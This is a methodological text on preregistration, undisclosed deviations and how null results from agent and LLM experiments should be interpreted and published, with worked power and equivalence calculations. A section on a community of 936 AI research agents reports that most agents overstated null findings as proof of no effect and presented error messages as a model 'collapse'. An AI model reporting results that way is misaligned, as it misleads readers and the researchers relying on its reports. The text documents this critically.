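Deviations go undisclosed partly because few people look for them. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3 percent had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Comparing a plan with a paper is slow, and researchers may not notice every difference between their own plan and paper.

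Editors don't always check whether authors followed their plans. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes a survey of 34 psychology editors, who said they checked about 65 percent of the time. They also said that a disclosed deviation wouldn't much change their opinion of a manuscript, but that they would react badly to finding an undisclosed one.

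*Psychological Science* has since dropped its pre-registration badge, which authors could earn even with a vague plan. It now requires them to state what they registered and where they deviated from it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, editors will look just as hard for flexible choices in unregistered studies. Otherwise, researchers could avoid scrutiny by not registering.

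Software could make it routine to check papers against their registrations. With RegCheck, a tool that Cummins and colleagues built, the user provides a registration and a paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The program finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they agree. The user sees the passages and can overrule the model.

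Cummins and colleagues advise against uploading both documents to a chatbot instead of using RegCheck. The chatbot's answer may depend on how the user words the request, and the provider can change the model without notice. If the chatbot compares several items in one reply, a mistake about the hypotheses can also affect its assessment of the analysis. Unless it quotes the exact passages, checking its answer takes as long as doing the comparison by hand. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating RegCheck's performance.

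Economists are also interested in using AI tools to check whether researchers kept to their plans. Clemens and Mahajan (2026) consider this use in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*.

A tool that reads only the plan and the paper can't detect a deviation that the paper conceals. If the note-taking researcher planned ten runs, carried out twelve and reported only ten, the two documents would still match.

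### What can be inferred about agent experiments

There seems to be no equivalent of these surveys for agent experiments. The only evidence so far is the lists of deviations in individual papers, such as the thirteen entries in Lencevicius's table. These lists show that plans change often, but they can't show how many changes go unreported, because researchers who publish a list are probably more open than most.

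*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of agents' long-term memory, lists every registered analysis with its recorded deviations and identifies two that affect the results. One is a comparison that the researchers added later as a diagnostic. The paper also corrects a formula in the plan that had the wrong sign. Each plan is a file in the project's code repository, but the paper withholds the identifiers that would date these files to keep its authors anonymous. Readers have to take the dates on trust until the authors release the identifiers.

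*Scientific Agents* (2026), which tests whether profession-specific instructions help agents with scientific tasks, describes its plan as a local file, not an external registration. The file is timestamped about 35 minutes before the first main run, and the researchers put it under version control the next morning. The paper discloses this and lists its main deviations from the plan. For example, the plan called for a confidence interval around the overall average, but the main analysis reports only the average. The researchers later added several intervals as sensitivity checks and did not claim significance from them.

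Undisclosed deviations are probably common in agent papers, as they are in human studies, because the causes that psychologists mentioned (honest mistakes, reviewers' requests and steps that seemed too routine to report) apply equally to people who run agents. Withdrawn models and faulty harnesses are further reasons to deviate. Vague plans probably achieve little, as in economics. It is much less certain that registration will reduce the share of positive results, since psychologists disagree about that even with hundreds of papers to compare.

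Agent researchers have an advantage because their harness can record every step of every run. An auditor could compare the plan with these logs as well as the paper, and confirm the model version, the step limit and the number of re-runs. Claesen and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect readers to search through raw data, but a program could do much of this for agent logs. RegCheck's website lists a tool for comparing papers with their code as coming soon (Cummins, 2026). Even complete logs of the reported runs wouldn't reveal runs that the researcher left out, though a provider's billing records might.

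A survey like Claesen's could start now, but it would be small. If it covered seven agent studies and all seven had undisclosed deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 59 to 100 percent. Measuring registration's effect on results would take far longer, because researchers would need about 140 registered agent studies and as many unregistered ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 79 to 64 percent in the share with a positive main result.

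## What a null result says and how it is published with equal weight

A result is null when the registered test doesn't detect the predicted effect. The effect may not exist, or the study may have been too small or too insensitive to detect it. Researchers need to say which of these explanations they can't rule out, and give the result the same prominence they would have given a positive one.

Failing to find an effect does not show that none exists, though it is easy to confuse the two. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), human experts reviewed papers written by AI agents. One agent had tried a few signals taken from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

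### What ten runs can miss

With five runs per condition, the note-taking study would detect a true rise in the success rate from 20 to 80 percent only 38 percent of the time, so a null result would be the usual outcome even if notes worked extremely well. Ten runs per condition would raise the chance of detection to 81 percent. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent about as reliably would take roughly 85 runs per condition.

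The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. With five runs per condition, it is a rise in success rate from about 8 to 92 percent. Few changes to an agent's instructions could have an effect that large, so a null result rules out almost no realistic benefit.

A null result is still evidence, and a reader can calculate its weight. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that notes do nothing and that they raise the success rate from 20 to 80 percent. The study would give a null result about 99 percent of the time in the first case and 62 percent in the second. After a null result, the reader should lower the probability that notes work from 50 percent to 62/(62 + 99), or about 39 percent.

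Power describes a study before it has results. Afterward, a confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs in each condition, the observed difference is zero, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −46 to +46 percentage points. The researcher can report that the success rates were equal in these ten runs, but cannot conclude that notes have no effect.

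A confidence interval can also show that an analysis has failed. Naboulsi repeated part of the fake-citation analysis within separate periods of the judge's work. In one period, the estimated odds of an invented citation were 9.1 times as high when the prompt asked for citations, with an interval from less than 0.001 to more than a billion. The result was non-significant only because the model could not estimate the effect.

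Larger studies have a smallest detectable effect too. In *Context Compression Is Not One Thing*, Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small language model answers questions better when a larger one has first rewritten the source passages in a terse symbolic format. They registered the prediction that the format's advantage over ordinary text would grow with the number of reasoning steps a question needs, but found no sign of this across 3,917 questions. They calculated that the study had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage that grew by 4 to 5 points, on a 100-point scale, between two-step and four-step questions. Their null result is therefore good evidence against an increase that large, but they could easily have missed an increase of 1 or 2 points.

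### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Researchers who want to conclude that an effect is negligible need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test the claim that the true difference lies below the negative margin and the claim that it lies above the positive one. If they can reject both claims at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the difference is within the margin. This is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval fits entirely between the two limits.

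Small studies rarely pass an equivalence test. With three successes in five runs in each condition, the 90 percent interval extends from about −42 to +42 points, and a 42-point difference is not negligible. If the note-taking researcher set a margin of 10 points, notes made no difference, and the agent succeeded half the time, the study would need about 430 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

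Researchers have to set the margin in advance for the same reason they have to set the primary metric in advance. Someone who has already seen an interval from −0.27 to +0.26 can always decide that a difference of 0.3 is negligible.

Cochran set a margin of 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 8 before testing whether reorganized notes would make an agent's graded answers worse. Cochran justified the margin as the largest loss of quality worth accepting in exchange for lower costs. The non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of an equivalence test, only needed to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Scores in the pilot had a standard deviation of about 1.19, so the power calculation gave a target of about 90 answers per version of the notes, and Cochran collected 240.

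Those 240 answers cover only 40 questions, so they aren't 240 independent observations. Cochran allowed for this by resampling whole questions to calculate the intervals, and the main interval still fell well inside the margin. The other comparisons are less clear:

| Comparison of new notes with old | Difference (95% interval) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | +0.01 (−0.27 to +0.26) | No loss as large as 0.5 |
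| Agent searches freely | +0.30 (+0.03 to +0.58) | A gain, possibly tiny |
| Harness loads the catalog first | −0.39 (−1.01 to +0.19) | Neither harm nor its absence |
| Correctness and completeness only | −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.05) | A real loss, but less than 0.5 |

The third row is a null result in the weak sense. Its interval includes zero, so the data don't show harm, but the interval also includes losses of up to a full point. In the last row, the difference is statistically significant but within the margin. That comparison covers only half of the 8-point scale, though, and if the margin were also halved, to 0.25, the result would not rule out an unacceptable loss.

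Poor measurement can help a test of this kind pass. A grader that gives almost every answer the same score will find little difference between any two versions. This is a concern here because Cochran's judge model agreed poorly with the human rater. The human scores for 144 answers gave a similar overall difference of +0.05, which is some reassurance, although Cochran was the rater.

A positive control guards against this problem by checking that the study can detect an effect the researcher already knows is there. The researcher studying note-taking could add a few runs in which the instructions reveal where the fault is. If the agent still failed as often as before, the set-up probably could not show a benefit from notes, and the null result would mean very little.

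### The fake-citation study's null

Naboulsi's main null result concerned questions about real but rarely cited works, which a model is unlikely to have memorized. If post-training rewards answers for looking well sourced, a model might be especially likely to invent sources for these questions. Naboulsi therefore predicted that invented citations would increase more steeply across training stages for obscure works than for well-known ones.

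For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent at the final stage. But the share rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the results did not support the prediction of a steeper rise for obscure ones.

Naboulsi ran only 12 of the 23 registered checkpoints, for lack of computing power, and didn't record the reduction at the time. Naboulsi found the discrepancy only on September 4, 2026, after the null result, by comparing the registered list of models with the one in the analysis.

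| | Registered | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 23 | 12 | 15 |
| Power at the 0.05 threshold | 97.5% | 73% | 83% |
| Power at the strictest corrected threshold | 90% | 54% | 69% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.21) | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01) |
| Naboulsi's reading | | Not supported, and uninformative | Not supported, with evidence against |

The odds ratio compares the rise per training stage for obscure works with the rise for well-known ones. A value of 1 means both rose equally steeply, and the prediction required a value above 1.

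The first analysis fell short of the plan's minimum power of 80 percent, so Naboulsi withdrew the stronger conclusion that post-training does not favor invention about obscure works. Calling the result "uninformative" may be slightly too harsh. If a reader initially gave the registered effect even odds, a null result at 73 percent power would lower its probability to about 22 percent. At the planned 97.5 percent power, the probability would have fallen below 3 percent, so the missing checkpoints made the null result much weaker evidence against the effect.

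Naboulsi then committed to adding three specific checkpoints from the registered list, reporting the result either way, and collecting no more data after that. Naboulsi also agreed in advance that, with adequate power, another null result would count as evidence against the prediction. An early calculation put the new power at 91 percent because it counted one base model twice; the correct figure was 83 percent. The result was null again.

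The confidence interval is more informative than the change in power. In the first analysis, the odds for obscure works could have risen up to 21 percent faster per stage than the odds for well-known works, but in the second, the upper limit was 1 percent. Naboulsi still qualifies the conclusion, because power at the strictest threshold was only 69 percent. The second analysis covers only four series of models, and the one base model it added invented citations about as often as post-trained ones, so the small reversal in direction may not hold for other models.

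The plan required two versions of the test to agree, one treating training stage as a scale and the other comparing base models with post-trained ones. In the second analysis, the base versus post-trained comparison became significant, and Naboulsi could have claimed partial success. But a breakdown by stage showed that invention rose less steeply for obscure works, the opposite of the prediction, and Naboulsi reported the prediction as unsupported.

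Low power in the first test would be a fair reason not to rule out the hypothesis, but it would not be evidence for it. A test with low power can miss a real effect, but the same data would be just as unsurprising if there were no effect. Naboulsi makes this point, and also declines to calculate power from the observed effect because that would only restate the p-value.

### What happens when nulls go missing

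Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its result. It leaves readers with too many positive findings and makes real effects look larger than they are.

Suppose notes raise the success rate from 20 to 80 percent, and 100 teams each run the ten-run study. About 38 get a significant result, which requires an observed difference of at least 80 percentage points. If only those teams publish, the average published effect is about 86 points, although the true effect is 60. The average over all 100 studies would be close to 60. Each of the 62 null results is weak evidence on its own, but readers need them to estimate the effect correctly.

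If notes do nothing and the agent succeeds half the time, about one team in 100 gets a significant result. A reader who sees only that team's paper cannot know about the other 99.

### Committing to equal weight in advance

Giving a null result equal weight means giving it the same place in the title, abstract and main text as a positive result would have had. Authors can always think of reasons to emphasize something else once they know the outcome, so they need to make the commitment in the plan. It can include:

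- a title for the null case, with the exact result that triggers it
- the registered verdict in the abstract, ahead of any secondary finding
- results for every registered condition, including a note of any that were never run
- a promise not to present a secondary finding as a consolation

Naboulsi registered a null title for each of the four experiments. For the experiment on training stages, it was *Citation Fabrication Does Not Cleanly Track Post-Training Stage*, to be used if invented citations rose by less than 10 percentage points during training. They rose by 52 points, so Naboulsi didn't use it. The null result came from a different test, which compared obscure works with well-known ones. Leaving the title unused was sensible, because it would have misled readers about the large overall rise, but it would have been better to tie the null title to the main prediction. The published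 title is a question that doesn't reveal the answer. The abstract reports that the prediction failed, but only after describing the study's strongest positive result.

Naboulsi had also registered a prediction about commercial models but tested none of them. The paper calls that prediction untested rather than unsupported. Listing it among the null results would lead readers to assume that there were data.

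Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, went further and set the wording of the conclusion in advance. The study gave two OpenAI models the same psychological theories, written either as ordinary prose or as labeled instructions about what to hold constant, what to change and what should happen. Each model turned each theory into a small program. Panossian predicted that the labeled format would make the two models' programs behave more alike, both when one input changed and when two did.

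To count as supported, each of these two hypotheses had to pass 27 criteria under each of two ways of scaling the data. Of the 108 checks, 19 passed. If a hypothesis was not supported, the plan required the paper to use a prescribed sentence saying that it "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" (SPECFORM is the study's name), followed by a list of every failed criterion.

Under one way of scaling the data, the labeled format reduced the distance between the models' programs by 0.52 when two inputs changed, on a measure that can't exceed 2. The plan required a reduction of at least 0.15, and the p-value of 0.001 was low enough to survive correction for all 20 tests in the study. Under the other scaling, the reduction was only 0.07. Panossian had registered a clause for this situation, under which "no secondary result may be offered as a partial or consolation finding". Authors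 may still report an interesting result under this clause, but they can't use it to soften the verdict. The abstract gives the verdict first, then reports the reduction and that it was about a tenth as large under the other scaling, below the required minimum.

These commitments govern how prominently a null result is published but can't make it more informative. Requiring all 108 checks to pass makes a positive verdict very convincing, but a real, moderate effect could easily fail one. Panossian also had no positive control and acknowledges that nobody knows how small an effect the study could have detected. This is some reason for concern because between 68 and 96 percent of the recorded responses to a changed input, depending on the output, were exactly zero.

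Bei and colleagues gave their null result less prominence than their positive one. They registered the prediction about reasoning steps as their primary hypothesis and a comparison with other ways of shortening text as an auxiliary one. The primary hypothesis failed and the auxiliary one succeeded. Their title refers only to the comparison, they call it the central finding in their discussion, and they give the null result a single sentence near the end of the abstract. They list several commitments that they believe kept them from promoting an auxiliary result to primary. Those commitments did protect the statistics, since the researchers registered the auxiliary comparison before collecting its data, and they explain the null result carefully in the paper. But a reader who only skims the abstract would probably not realize that the main prediction had failed.

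### Registered Reports and a registry for AI safety

An author's promise to publish a null result is easier to trust when a journal has also committed to publishing it, as it does when it accepts a Registered Report before the results exist. The authors then gain little by hiding a null result, and reviewers can object to low statistical power while there is still time to fix it.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because many Registered Reports are replications, and because researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt. But the 193 pairs of preregistered and unregistered psychology studies showed almost no gap, so the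 guarantee of publication that comes with a Registered Report may matter more than registration alone.

AI researchers have made little use of Registered Reports. In a column whose newest reference is from 2019, Gundersen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reported that none of the twenty leading AI journals accepted them, although more than 250 journals across all fields did. Gundersen also found no Registered Reports on AI elsewhere.

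Gundersen finds some real limits to using Registered Reports in AI. They don't suit theoretical work or early exploration. The extra round of review takes time, which is a serious drawback when another team may publish the same idea first. AI researchers also publish mainly at annual conferences, most of which review each paper once, against a single deadline. Gundersen rejects the broader objections. For example, an earlier survey classified 81 percent of papers at top AI conferences as experimental, which counters the claim that most AI research is theoretical. Gundersen set out to make a case against Registered Reports but concludes that there isn't one, and that journals should offer them.

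Delay is probably the biggest obstacle for agent experiments, because a provider may withdraw the model while reviewers are still reading the plan. Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study for the next eligible model, which would help because the review could finish before that model exists. Gundersen suggests that a conference with several deadlines a year could review the plan in one round and the finished paper in a later one. That should be feasible for agent experiments that take only days to run.

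*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post, proposes a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could then avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated systems could eventually combine evidence from thousands of small experiments.

The post also raises problems: much safety research is private, experienced reviewers may have better uses for their time, and some results could be dangerous to publish. Leaving a registered study unpublished might also reveal something. The post concludes that a full registry probably isn't worthwhile and suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

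The experiment with economists gives some reason to doubt that grants would work. Prefilled forms brought in some missing results, but also offering money or assistance brought in no more. Sending safety researchers a prefilled form might therefore be a better first step, and would cost almost nothing.

### What 936 research agents did with negative findings

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a research community formed by AI agents, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues observed in 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

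The agents reported their negative findings. Only 22.6 percent of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis, and agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Equal credit may have encouraged agents to report negative results, but the low share of positive results could also reflect the topics or the agents' willingness to test ideas that were unlikely to work.

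Equal credit had made null results visible, but the agents were much worse at interpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68 percent treated the lack of significance as proof of no effect. According to Times Higher Education, Ahmad and colleagues found that agents often overstated null findings when the evaluation relied only on a paper's text.

Some apparent findings came from technical failures. Maier reports that agents plotted thousands of error messages, caused by exceeding a provider's usage limits, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A harness that fails equally often in both conditions can also produce a null result. If an agent fails all ten runs in a test of whether notes help it, the researcher should read the logs before concluding that they don't.

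Reviewers can also discourage honest reporting. In a test on the agents' own journal, referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had described the limitation. If human reviewers behave like this, a researcher who admits that a null result comes from a study with low power may do worse in review than one who doesn't.

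### Whether a weak null deserves equal weight

Giving a null result equal prominence can seem wasteful when the study had little chance of finding anything. Readers have limited time, and a thousand null results from ten-run experiments would mostly show that ten runs are too few. The online post about a safety registry makes the related point that researchers' failure to make a technique work is almost no evidence against it if they weren't competent. On this view, the space a result gets should depend on how much readers can learn from it.

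The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If a reader starts with even odds between no effect and a rise from 20 to 80 percent, a null result in the note-taking study lowers the probability that notes work from 50 to 39 percent. A positive result from the same ten runs would be far more informative, raising the probability to about 97 percent, because chance alone so rarely produces one.

However, this is a reason for readers to change their beliefs by different amounts, which they can do only if they see both kinds of result. Several weak null results can also be strong evidence together. If ten teams independently ran the study and all got a null result, the reader's probability that notes have such a large effect would fall from 50 percent to about 1 percent. A reader who knew of only one or two of those studies would still think the effect quite possible.

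Giving less space to uninformative studies is reasonable if the decision comes before the results and applies to positive ones too. A journal that rejects every ten-run study doesn't bias the evidence, but rejecting only those with null results turns a true effect of 60 points into a published average of 86. Reviewers of a Registered Report can judge from its plan how informative the study will be, and a researcher working alone can do the same by stating the smallest detectable effect before the first run.

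For the note-taking study, that might mean a two-page report whatever the outcome. The registered title for the null case could be "Ten runs leave open whether notes help an agent repair one fault", and the abstract would give the number of successes in each condition and the confidence interval. If the researcher thinks such a paper wouldn't be worth publishing, they would need to add more runs before the study begins.
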